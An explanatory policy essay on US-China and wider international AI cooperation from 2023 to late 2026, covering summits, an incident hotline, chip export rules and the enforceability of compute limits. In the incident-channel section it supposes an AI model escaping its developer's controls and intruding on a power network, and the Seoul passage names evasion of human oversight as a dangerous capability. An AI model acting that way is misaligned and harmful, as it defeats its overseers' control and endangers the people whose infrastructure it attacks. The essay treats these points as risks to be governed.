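# Is the Window for International AI Cooperation Closing?

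## What would it mean for the window to close?

International cooperation on artificial intelligence (AI) is what governments do together to manage the risks of the technology. It ranges from officials meeting occasionally to discuss their concerns to a possible treaty limiting what anyone may build. Some people argue that governments must agree on such limits soon, because agreement gets harder each year. Others think governments will agree only once the dangers are clearer. People usually describe this dispute in terms of a closing window, which covers two separate questions: whether governments would sign an agreement, and whether anyone could still uphold it afterwards.

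The argument is mostly about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Developers train such a model by running huge amounts of data through specialised chips while a program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the output is good. Compute is the computing power, mostly from those chips, used to train and run models. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the decisions that very fast AI progress would force on society, estimates that the compute in notable training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. In *The Closing Window*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett (2026) estimates that training a frontier model takes 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few. Proposals for limits concentrate on training because inspectors can find a building with 100,000 chips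 much more easily than a rack with eight.

Any agreement on frontier AI depends above all on the United States and China. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), a study from the London policy institute Chatham House, treats their rivalry as the main obstacle to binding rules. That rivalry is also why rules would mean little without them. For 2025, the study gives reported private AI investment of $110 billion in the United States and expected AI investment of $98 billion in China. The two figures measure slightly different things, but together the two countries outspend everyone else. Barnett sees an advantage in this concentration because the states that lead in AI also lead the two main groups of allies, so they could strike a deal between themselves and each bring in its partners.

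A government that fears frontier AI has reason to want an agreement, because if it restrained only its own companies, a dangerous model built abroad would still threaten it and it might fall behind a rival. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes how the country most willing to take shortcuts on safety gets ahead, and more careful countries lower their own standards to keep up. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, concludes that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, go further and argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. Before Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in September 2026, worry about catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of their agenda, according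 to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026).

### The ladder of cooperation

Agreements on AI vary greatly in how much a state gives up and how much it must be able to see of the other side, and they can be roughly ranked from least to most demanding.

| Rung | What the governments do | What each would have to check |
|---|---|---|
| Talks | Officials meet and exchange views on risks | Almost nothing |
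| Incident hotlines | Each side warns the other of serious AI accidents | Whether the other side calls, and answers |
| Shared norms | Both declare certain uses out of bounds | Conduct, often inside secret military systems |
| Information sharing | Each passes on testing methods, data-centre locations or news of what its models can do | Whether the information is true and complete |
| Verified limits on training | Each accepts a cap on the compute used to train one model, and lets others inspect | Every large cluster of chips on the other's territory |

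By early December 2026 the United States and China were on the lower rungs. In September they set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both governments' announcements. They match almost word for word, except that the American one uses "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese one uses "AI". *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit produced no formal AI agreement beyond this.

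A norm followed in November, when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The scope is unclear because Bessent referred first to "any military decisions" and later to a "major military operation", a much narrower category (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither government has explained how the norm would work.

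Information sharing was still only planned. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that, before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Neither country had accepted a verified limit on training.

Governments can reach a given level of cooperation and still achieve very little. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that leaders' endorsement alone yields "a channel rather than a process". A process also requires each government to have agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise the next step.

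Each level of cooperation has its own window, because each depends on different conditions. When Trump agreed to the incident channel in September, he also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. That left room for a hotline but not for a limit on training. The Shenzhen norm came in the same week that the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. Bessent saw no conflict between the two, and at that level of cooperation there may be none, because neither side has to give up its position in the AI race to accept a norm about human involvement.

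Over longer periods, too, one rung can become harder to reach while another does not. A military clash between the two countries would end their talks overnight but leave every data centre in place. Over ten calm years, officials might meet every spring while chips spread to so many places that nobody could verify a cap on training. Barnett does think the lower rungs can help states reach the higher ones. If states told each other where their main data centres are and how capable their models have become, they would prepare for later inspections, and each would know sooner if the other came close to something dangerous.

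### Willingness and enforceability

From here on, a "window" means a period when an agreement of a given kind is both politically possible and still enforceable. Willingness is the chance that the governments an agreement needs would sign it. Enforceability is the chance that, once it is signed, states could check and uphold it well enough for it to work. Verification is the means states use to check on one another.

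Barnett describes what enforcing the top rung would involve. States would ban training runs above a set amount of compute. They would gather all but the smallest clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, monitor the hardware to confirm that nobody was running banned training there, and track new chips from the factory so that none went elsewhere. They would also restrict research that lets developers do more with less compute. Rival states would verify all of this. People could keep using existing models. Enforceability is the chance that the whole arrangement holds, and one large gap, such as a hidden site big enough for a major training run, could defeat it.

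Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that states can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Chatham House mainly doubts that governments would sign such an agreement. It argues that China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights and training processes, and that the United States has no incentive to bind its industry by treaty when it can regulate at home if it chooses. Neither objection settles whether inspection would work if governments did sign.

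Willingness to sign an agreement and the ability to enforce it can move in opposite directions, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that all large training runs now take place in thirty known data centres, and that few leaders see any danger. Willingness to sign a training limit is 10 per cent and enforceability is 80 per cent. The chance of a working agreement is the product of the two, 8 per cent. Ten years later, a serious accident has raised willingness to 60 per cent, but chips have spread to thousands of sites and enforceability has dropped to 10 per cent. The product is now 6 per cent, so a working agreement is slightly less likely even though leaders are six times as willing to sign. If willingness had been 35 per cent and enforceability 50 per cent at some point in between, the chance would have been highest then, at 17.5 per cent.

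The example treats willingness and enforceability as separate, but in practice each affects the other. If Wagman is right that a state restrains itself only when it trusts that its rival is bound, then a fall in enforceability also lowers willingness. Governments that fear the consequences of a race could also make an agreement more enforceable by accepting stricter checks. Barnett thinks that world leaders are unlikely to accept intrusive inspection today but might do so if they believed it necessary to avoid a race to catastrophe. As a precedent, Barnett cites the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union opened nuclear sites to each other's inspectors despite deep mistrust.

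### Harder, much more costly, irreversible

People who say the window is closing may mean one of three things. The first is that agreement has become harder, so the parties need more effort or persuasion to reach the same result. For example, a state that refuses inspectors makes agreement harder, but it can change its mind next year.

An agreement may still be within reach but require the parties to give up far more than they would have at the start. In Barnett's example, states that stopped trusting the devices that monitor chips could, as a last resort, switch the chips off and let a rival's inspectors confirm it. The limit would hold, but the states would lose everything useful that those chips had been doing. Lock-in is the usual term for a situation in which past choices have increased what the parties must give up to change course.

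A loss is irreversible if no amount of money or effort could restore the old position. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Once thousands of people have downloaded a model, no government can recall it. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem even for a model that never left its developer, since a state could destroy every copy and still have no way to prove it had.

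Barnett lists fifteen developments that could take away governments' option of restraint, and rates four of them reversible, six difficult to reverse and five almost impossible to reverse. All five in the worst category are among the ten technical developments. The other five developments are political, and include lobbying by AI companies and the refusal of inspection. The ratings are judgements, not measurements, but if they are right, willingness can return after a bad decade, while enforceability often can't be recovered once it is lost.

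Official talks between the United States and China are an example of a recurring window, one that can close and reopen. Fudan University traces the talks to a meeting of the two presidents in San Francisco in November 2023, which led to a first round in Geneva in May 2024. More than two years passed without another official round, a gap that Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, finds remarkable given the pace of the technology. In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to restart the talks, and the two governments could resume meeting much as before.

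A government that misses its chance loses the time until the next opening if the window recurs, but loses the agreement itself if the window closes for good. Both patterns can apply to the same rung. Political openings for a training limit might come every few years, with less that inspectors could check each time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that treaties and institutions can take years to negotiate, so the last useful moment to begin may come well before enforcement fails.

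### Two rival theses

Barnett's paper, published in August 2026, starts from the premise that governments may one day conclude that the risks of AI warrant restraint, whether or not they think so now. Restraint would then depend on conditions that exist today. Most AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres, a small number of factories make virtually all the advanced chips, and current models are, in Barnett's assessment, not yet catastrophically dangerous. These conditions are eroding, in some respects permanently, as chips spread, training methods improve and models become more capable. Nobody knows how to recognise the point of no return before passing it, so Barnett advises governments to act early by tracking chips, keeping chip production concentrated, developing ways to monitor chips, watching what models can do, and pursuing diplomacy. These measures would keep a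 halt to AI development possible without imposing one, and Barnett considers the burden small.

A Chatham House study published in March 2026, before that year's meetings between Trump and Xi, argues that binding agreement on AI is close to impossible for now. Washington and Beijing both regard AI as essential to their standing in the world, international institutions cannot compel them, and regulators have far less money and expertise than the companies they would oversee. The study also argues that international regimes have seldom come from foresight. The Chernobyl disaster prompted international norms on nuclear safety, and the 2008 financial crisis brought stronger capital requirements for banks. In a crisis, leaders have to decide quickly, opponents lose some of their power to block action, and doing nothing starts to look worse than coordinating. Chatham House writes that a substantive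 and durable system for AI "may instead emerge only in response to a crisis situation".

Chatham House finds that governance after a crisis works best where institutions, technical expertise and monitoring already exist. Without any preparation, the world would still get rules after a crisis, but they would probably be bad. The study does not call a crisis desirable or advise governments to wait for one.

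Barnett's thesis is mainly about whether a training limit could be enforced, and Chatham House's is mainly about whether governments would agree to one. Both could be true, in which case governments may become ready to sign a limit just after they have lost the means to enforce it. Some sceptics go further than Chatham House and argue that pressing for limits before the risks are clear wastes effort or does harm, so they disagree with Barnett about what to do now. The open question between Barnett and Chatham House is whether a crisis grave enough to move both governments would come while inspectors could still find the chips.

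## Has international AI cooperation narrowed since 2023?

The diplomatic record since 2023 is mainly evidence about governments' willingness to cooperate, because none has yet signed an AI agreement that would need inspectors. In that time governments have held four global summits, opened one treaty for signature and created new bodies at the United Nations. The United States and China began official talks, let them lapse and began again. Whether cooperation has narrowed depends on how it is measured. Four measures are useful: how many governments took part, how binding their commitments were, how much attention they gave to severe risks (mass casualties, or AI systems that people can no longer control), and whether the United States and China both joined.

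### Bletchley, Geneva and Seoul

The first summit took place at Bletchley Park, England, on 1 and 2 November 2023. The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and named cybersecurity and biotechnology as particular concerns. They promised to identify shared risks and develop their own policies in response, but accepted no legal duties.

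At the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, the British government asked the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead an international scientific report on the risks of AI. On the second day, a smaller group of governments, which did not include China, agreed with leading companies that governments should help test new models before release. So even in 2023, the United States and China had agreed on a description of the danger but had no shared plan for dealing with it.

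The US–China talks that grew out of that month's presidential meeting in San Francisco took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Yang Tao, head of the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, chaired for China, and Seth Center of the State Department and Tarun Chhabra of the White House chaired for the United States. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, published the Chinese readout and found very limited consensus and no material outcome in it.

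The two delegations also had different aims. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Beijing saw the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as it had once used climate talks. Washington sent security officials to discuss the technology's risks. If that reading is right, just holding the meeting could count as a success for Beijing, even if it settled nothing and so failed for Washington.

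A week after Geneva, South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit in Seoul. Leaders of ten countries and the European Union signed the Seoul Declaration, but China did not. At a separate ministers' session, 27 countries and the European Union signed a statement that went further than Bletchley on severe risks. They agreed to work towards thresholds, the levels of capability at which a model would pose severe risks without proper safeguards. Their examples of such capabilities included helping with chemical or biological weapons and evading human oversight. China took part in the ministers' session but did not sign the statement.

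Sixteen companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, made the most specific promises in Seoul. Each agreed to publish a plan for managing severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep those risks below a set limit. The pledges were voluntary and each company chose its own limit, but they covered the decision to build a model, which governments had avoided.

### A treaty, and the split in Paris

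The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, then under the Biden administration, signed on the first day, as did the United Kingdom, Israel, the European Union and six smaller European states, but China did not. A government takes on the treaty's duties only if it ratifies the treaty, which needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council members, to enter into force.

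The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence requires its parties to ensure that AI use respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must assess risks and give people a way to challenge harmful decisions. Each party may apply these duties directly to private companies or deal with companies by other means. The treaty excludes national defence and most research and development before release, and it lets parties exempt national security. A company could therefore train a dangerous frontier model in a country that had ratified the convention, and the convention would mostly not cover the training. It is the deepest legal commitment in the record, but it has almost no bearing on a training limit.

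France and India chaired the third summit, in Paris in February 2025. The organisers dropped "safety" from the title and called it the AI Action Summit. About 60 countries and organisations, including China, endorsed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused.

The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit statement for different reasons. Washington objected to the direction of the talks, with Vice President JD Vance telling the summit that excessive regulation could kill a promising industry. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal enough with national security. If that explanation was sincere, Britain's refusal was not a retreat from cooperation.

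Governments also kept talking in smaller groups after the Paris summit. In May 2025, three months after Britain declined to sign the Paris statement that China had signed, British and Chinese officials met in Beijing for a dialogue on AI. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the UK Hold a Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists officials from several technology and planning agencies, and the head of the ministry's arms control department chaired for China.

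### The United Nations, New Delhi and Shanghai

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence each year without prescribing policy. The dialogue is a meeting open to all UN members, and the Assembly set its first two sessions for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Both bodies deal only with civilian AI, and neither can require a state to do anything.

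The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance by consensus, but the consensus did not last. In February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour of the panel's members, and the United States and Paraguay voted against. The panel can work without American approval, but it will have trouble influencing the United States, where most frontier models are developed.

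The fourth summit, called the AI Impact Summit, met in New Delhi the same month. More than 80 countries endorsed its declaration, this time including the United States, the United Kingdom and China. The declaration dealt mostly with access to AI, economic growth and development, and its commitments were voluntary. The Trump administration had rejected a similar text a year earlier, but it could accept this one because the декlaration required very little of any government and avoided binding rules.

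China has also been building its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in Shanghai in July 2025, emphasizing sharing the technology with developing countries, and it took shape in July 2026. It appeals to poorer states because they have few other ways to influence a technology that two countries dominate. The United States is unlikely to join. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, Trump's chief science and technology adviser, rejecting any "globalist scheme of control" for AI.

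### Washington and Beijing start again

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to hold intergovernmental talks on AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported China's announcement of the talks. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun gave no date or agenda for them. In *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists consulted by Stanford University's DigiChina project were unsure how promising the new channels were.

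The talks restarted in September at the eighth round of US–China trade consultations, held in the United States shortly before Xi's state visit. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry described this as the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism. Diplomats and security officials had led the Geneva talks. Trade officials meet often, so the change put AI talks on a more regular schedule, but disputes over tariffs or chips could now disrupt them more easily.

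The state visit ran from 23 to 25 September. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists AI as one of the eight items. For the new dialogue, the item provides only for an exchange of views on "risks and benefits related to AI", next in November 2026. Neither the dialogue nor the incident channel restrains any developer. Separately, the ministry said the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

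The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) is the American counterpart to the Chinese text. It uses the term "super intelligence", which Trump had already used in an address to the United Nations that month. Stan reports that it puts the next exchange "by" November, while the Chinese text says "in" November. The new term did not mean that Washington was more willing to accept international rules, since it had also asked the G20, the group of major economies, not to govern AI. Kratsios welcomed the dialogue but warned that it must not "drift toward global governance".

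Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, wanted that kind of broader discussion. In October he called for the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). The two governments had therefore set up a forum while disagreeing about what it might lead to. A working hotline could satisfy an American official but seem to a Chinese official like the first step towards a global system.

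The summit still mattered to people who had expected little from it. Wu (2026) found no major breakthrough but reported that analysts valued the working groups (*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw an attempt to make stability less dependent on the two presidents' personal relations.

### An incident channel without a definition of an incident

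A channel for AI incidents could prevent a serious misunderstanding. Suppose an American company's model escapes the company's controls and breaks into a Chinese power company's network. Chinese officials would see an intrusion from the United States and might take it for an attack. American officials could call promptly to explain what had happened and how to contain the model.

For that to work, officials on both sides need to know when to call. After the September summit, Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had made clear which incidents would qualify or what notice each side would have to give. Stan reports that before the summit the United States had proposed alerts for incidents that amount to national security threats. But the White House's published account did not define an incident. In the power company example,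 the developer might at first regard the escape as a technical fault, and by the time American officials saw a security threat, the Chinese side could already have responded.

As of mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff or run the channel, or what either side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article cites Christopher LaRoche, who wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the countries lack shared criteria for giving notice and a common idea of how to respond. Cold War leaders in Washington and Moscow also had crisis contacts, but they already agreed on what a nuclear launch was, while no such agreement exists about a serious AI incident.

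The Chinese side seems to have seen the same gaps. In early October, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a preview of the November talks by the Chinese state-media account Yuyuan Tantian, said the notification rules should specify which events a government must report, how quickly, what information it must share and what happens if it fails to report. It also said the two sides should first agree on grades of risk, including what counts as a severe loss of control over a model. A hotline with these rules would demand much more of governments than the one the two presidents announced, because they would be answerable for failing to report an event.

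Yuyuan Tantian was also optimistic about timing. The account spoke with people on both sides, including a California state senator who thought California could act before Washington, and concluded that the "policy window" had opened and both governments were willing. People close to the Chinese negotiating team told the account that time had been very short in September and that the two sides had left the specific problems for November.

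### Did the November exchange take place?

There is no public sign that it did. On 8 October a reporter asked Mao Ning, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson, when the China-US AI dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Mao referred the question to the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn's short news item *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. Her answer is consistent with the dialogue having moved from diplomats to trade officials, but she may just have been avoiding giving a date.

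The best evidence that something was under way is a speech by US Treasury Secretary Bessent to the National Committee on US–China Relations. He said that the United States had begun on a new round of AI dialogue with China and that the two governments were building a direct warning channel. Sputnik, the Russian state news agency, reported the remarks in Chinese translation on 11 November (*美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话*, 2026). The wording could mean that talks had started or that officials were still preparing them, and the report mentions no meeting, participants or results.

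Six days later, EconoTimes reported that the governments had not announced a date. By then Bessent had put two subjects on the expected American agenda: checks on advanced systems before release and human authority over consequential decisions. China's September summary included neither. On 24 November, the Caixin commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the exchange as scheduled for November. In it, Gilad Abiri proposed that the dialogue next take up what developers must do before they release a system, which is close to Bessent's first item.

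Officials may have met privately, or may have counted conversations around the Shenzhen summit of 19 November, where Trump and Xi discussed AI, as the promised exchange. Either way, by early December there was no published definition of an incident and no public outcome from the dialogue. One can say with confidence only that the two governments had agreed to keep talking.

Reports from Shenzhen were mixed. Trump argued that rules could slow innovation, and Xi wanted people to stay in charge of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from the news aggregator BigGo Finance, describes an agreement on minimum guardrails for AI safety. Bessent did not claim such a civilian agreement afterwards and spoke instead of the understanding on human involvement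 in military decisions. The guardrails may be a loose description of that understanding, so counting them as a separate commitment would be unwise.

### New chip restrictions in the same week

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department filed its rule on advanced chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The American law firm Morrison Foerster explains the rule in its guide *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips for data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

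The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because the department saw a high risk that buyers there would divert the chips to China. Companies headquartered in the United States can still receive chips in those countries without a licence if the exporter reports the transaction. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met.

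In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives committee on China, praised the rule for helping to "protect America's lead in the AI race". Guo Jiakun called it economic coercion, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). He said it ran counter to common understandings between the United States and China, and promised that China would take the measures needed to protect its interests.

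Yet Xi met Trump two days after that protest, and the meeting was friendly. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes hand-holding and a brief hug alongside unresolved disputes over AI chips. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new curbs would test the détente. The talks survived the chip dispute, but that is poor evidence that China would accept a training limit, which would cap the same capacity that Washington is trying to deny it. Chinese leaders would have some reason to suspect that such a cap was another export control.

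Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. AsiaOne reports that they would probably decide the fate of a tariff truce and planned duty cuts there, which would leave less time for AI. The United States, as host, had also already asked the G20 to stay out of AI governance.

### Where the four measures disagree

The table shows how the main agreements score on the four measures. The scores for severe risks are based on the texts that governments endorsed, and a summit's side events could score differently.

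| Agreement or body | Participants | Depth of obligation | Attention to severe risks | United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Political declaration | High | Both endorsed it |
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | 2 countries | No agreed outcome | Risks discussed | Both took part |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU among leaders; 27 and the EU among ministers | Political declarations | High | Only the United States signed |
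| Council of Europe convention, September 2024 | 10 first signatories, including the EU | Binding on those that ratify, once in force | Low | Only the United States signed |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations | Political declaration | Low | Only China endorsed it |
| UN panel and Dialogue, from August 2025 | Open to all UN members | Reports and discussion | One subject among many | The United States opposed the panel's appointment |
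| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries | Voluntary declaration | Low | Both endorsed it |
| Washington, September 2026 | 2 countries | Dialogue and an incident channel without published terms | Risks and incidents on the agenda | Both agreed |

International AI cooperation has gained participants since 2023. The Paris statement had about twice as many supporters as the Bletchley Declaration, New Delhi had more again, and the UN Dialogue is open to everyone. But governments sign more readily when they have to give up less, so broad support for a text about access to AI is weak evidence that the same governments would accept limits on AI.

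Countries' obligations to cooperate on AI have deepened little since 2023. The exception is the Council of Europe convention, which is legally binding but mostly doesn't cover frontier training. The Washington channel goes one step beyond talks, so by autumn 2026 the United States and China had agreed to slightly more than they had in Geneva. The channel will have little practical effect until they settle when to use it and who answers it.

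Attention to severe risks fell after the Seoul summit, where ministers discussed thresholds for dangerous models. The declarations of the next two summits were largely about other things. Washington and Beijing returned to the subject in September 2026, but produced no text comparable to what the ministers wrote in Seoul. People who regard the global summits as the main forum will see a long decline, while those who think only Washington and Beijing matter may see a recovery.

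Since 2023, the window for cooperation between the United States and China has closed and reopened, at least for talks and hotlines. The two countries endorsed the same declaration at Bletchley, split over the next three agreements that either of them signed, and came together again in New Delhi and Washington. The American position changed a great deal even within one administration. Trump's government refused the Paris statement three weeks after taking office, and 19 months later it set up a dialogue with China.

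One can argue that cooperation has narrowed by considering both how many countries took part and whether they addressed severe risks. Bletchley is the only event in the table where a broad group of countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a warning about catastrophic harm. Since then, governments have produced widely endorsed texts with little about severe risks, or discussed severe risks in smaller groups. Getting a broad group to endorse such a warning again would take either a global forum that the United States trusts or a bilateral deal that other countries are willing to join, and neither existed in late 2026.

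There were no binding limits in 2023, so the claim that cooperation has narrowed since then cannot rest on their loss. The claim also depends on which summits are compared, since cooperation declined sharply between Bletchley and Paris but improved between Paris and Washington. Three years of summits are too short a record to distinguish a trend from the effect of a change of president. The summit record also leaves out enforceability, which could have been falling the whole time regardless of what leaders signed.

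## Does the spread of AI capability make agreement harder?

Each year, more companies and countries can build or run powerful AI. This spread could make a limit on AI training harder to negotiate, because more governments would have to consent to it, and harder to enforce, because more people could break it without anyone noticing.

The spread of AI capability can make a treaty harder to negotiate without making it much harder to verify, or the other way round. If India, France and Saudi Arabia each built one enormous data centre for frontier training, negotiators would have three more governments to satisfy, but inspectors would have only three more buildings to visit. If American and Chinese firms instead split their chips among 5,000 small sites at home, the two governments could still sign a treaty, but neither could be sure that the other was keeping it.

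### Chips that nobody has counted

Inspectors can enforce a training limit only if they know where the chips are. Smuggled chips leave no reliable paperwork, and Barnett describes two further problems that governments might create. A state that expected a ban could stockpile chips beforehand, so serious talk of a treaty might make the treaty harder to enforce. States might also refuse to open military data centres to inspectors, and then even a government that had counted its chips honestly could not prove it to a rival.

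Barnett rates losing track of existing chips as difficult to reverse. A determined government could recover chips from a few hidden facilities, but chips scattered across many countries might stay lost.

A single smuggling operation can be large enough to matter. Barnett cites a March 2026 case in which US prosecutors charged a technology company's co-founder with diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia AI chips to China. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives a price of about $500,000 for sixteen H100s, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a standard unit. At that price, $2.5 billion would buy about 80,000 H100s.

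Researchers measure a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. If each H100 chip did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a plausible rate for training, a cluster of 80,000 could complete 10²⁶ operations in about five weeks. That is about 25 times the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1, a well-known Chinese model from early 2025. Nobody outside government seems to know how many such chips China has. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* offers only the hope that the US government secretly keeps a credible estimate.

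New chips are easier to track because only a few factories make them. Those factories rely on a handful of suppliers for high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, and for the machines that print the finest circuits. Barnett thinks this concentration would be hard to restore once lost, but doesn't expect a radically simpler way of making chips soon.

Rapid growth in AI compute also helps inspectors in one way. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports that the world's stock tripled in 2025. If it tripled again in the first year of tracking, inspectors would have a record of two-thirds of it by the end of that year. The other third would still be untracked, and the later tracking began, the more untracked compute there would be.

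Distributed training could make small sites as useful as large ones. Developers normally put their chips in one place because the chips must exchange data constantly during training. Newer methods reduce that traffic, so separate clusters can train one model over ordinary internet connections. Barnett points to a model with 72 billion weights that a small group trained over the internet. The largest open models have about forty times as many weights, so this is evidence that the method works, but not that it can yet produce a frontier model.

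Barnett rates advances in distributed training as difficult to reverse. Governments could cap the memory of unmonitored clusters, inspect smaller clusters, or ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) favour limiting how much data can flow in and out of a group of chips. The chips could still be used to answer users' questions, which requires little data transfer, but could not usefully join a distributed training run. Inspectors would need physical access to the chips but would not have to see any code.

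### How quickly a training threshold wears out

Even if inspectors found every large cluster, a fixed threshold for training compute would protect less each year because algorithmic progress lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

If a capability needs 10²⁶ operations today, a treaty might ban runs above 10²⁵ operations to keep anyone from reaching it. At the slow rate, where the compute needed falls threefold each year, the capability would need about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations after two years, so the ban would still just cover it. At the fast rate of sixtyfold each year, it would need only about 2.8 × 10²², and a developer could reach it legally with less than a three-hundredth of the permitted compute.

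Scher and colleagues propose stricter rules that would ban runs above 10²⁴ operations, require approval for runs above 10²², and allow no more than sixteen H100s' worth of chips together outside monitored sites. The table applies three rates of progress to the same capability, using the chip speed given above and without accounting for memory limits.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Operations needed after two years | Time until 10²⁴ operations are enough | Training time on 16 H100s after two years |
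|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 4.2 years | 55 years |
| 10-fold | 10²⁴ | 2 years | 5 years |
| 60-fold | 2.8 × 10²² | 1.1 years | 50 days |

At the slow rate, a small hidden cluster would pose no threat for many years, and governments could review the threshold every few years. At the fast rate, they would have to lower it about 60-fold every year and would soon be inspecting machines that a university department could afford. Negotiators who don't know the rate cannot write a sensible schedule into a treaty. If they overestimate it, they will ban a lot of harmless work and lose support for the limit, but if they underestimate it, the limit will stop working even if everyone obeys it.

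The estimates vary so much partly because developers rarely publish how much compute they use. The factor of 3 comes from models built between 2012 and 2023, and covers only the first main stage of training. The factor of 60 comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by Barnett's own institute, MIRI. It tracked the least compute that any model from 2023 to 2025 had used to reach each level of capability. The 60 depends on the author's judgement about how much weight to give each level, and the median of the same data is 16.

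Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of a factor of 10, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. The middle row of the table is therefore the most reasonable one to plan around, but only slightly more so than the others.

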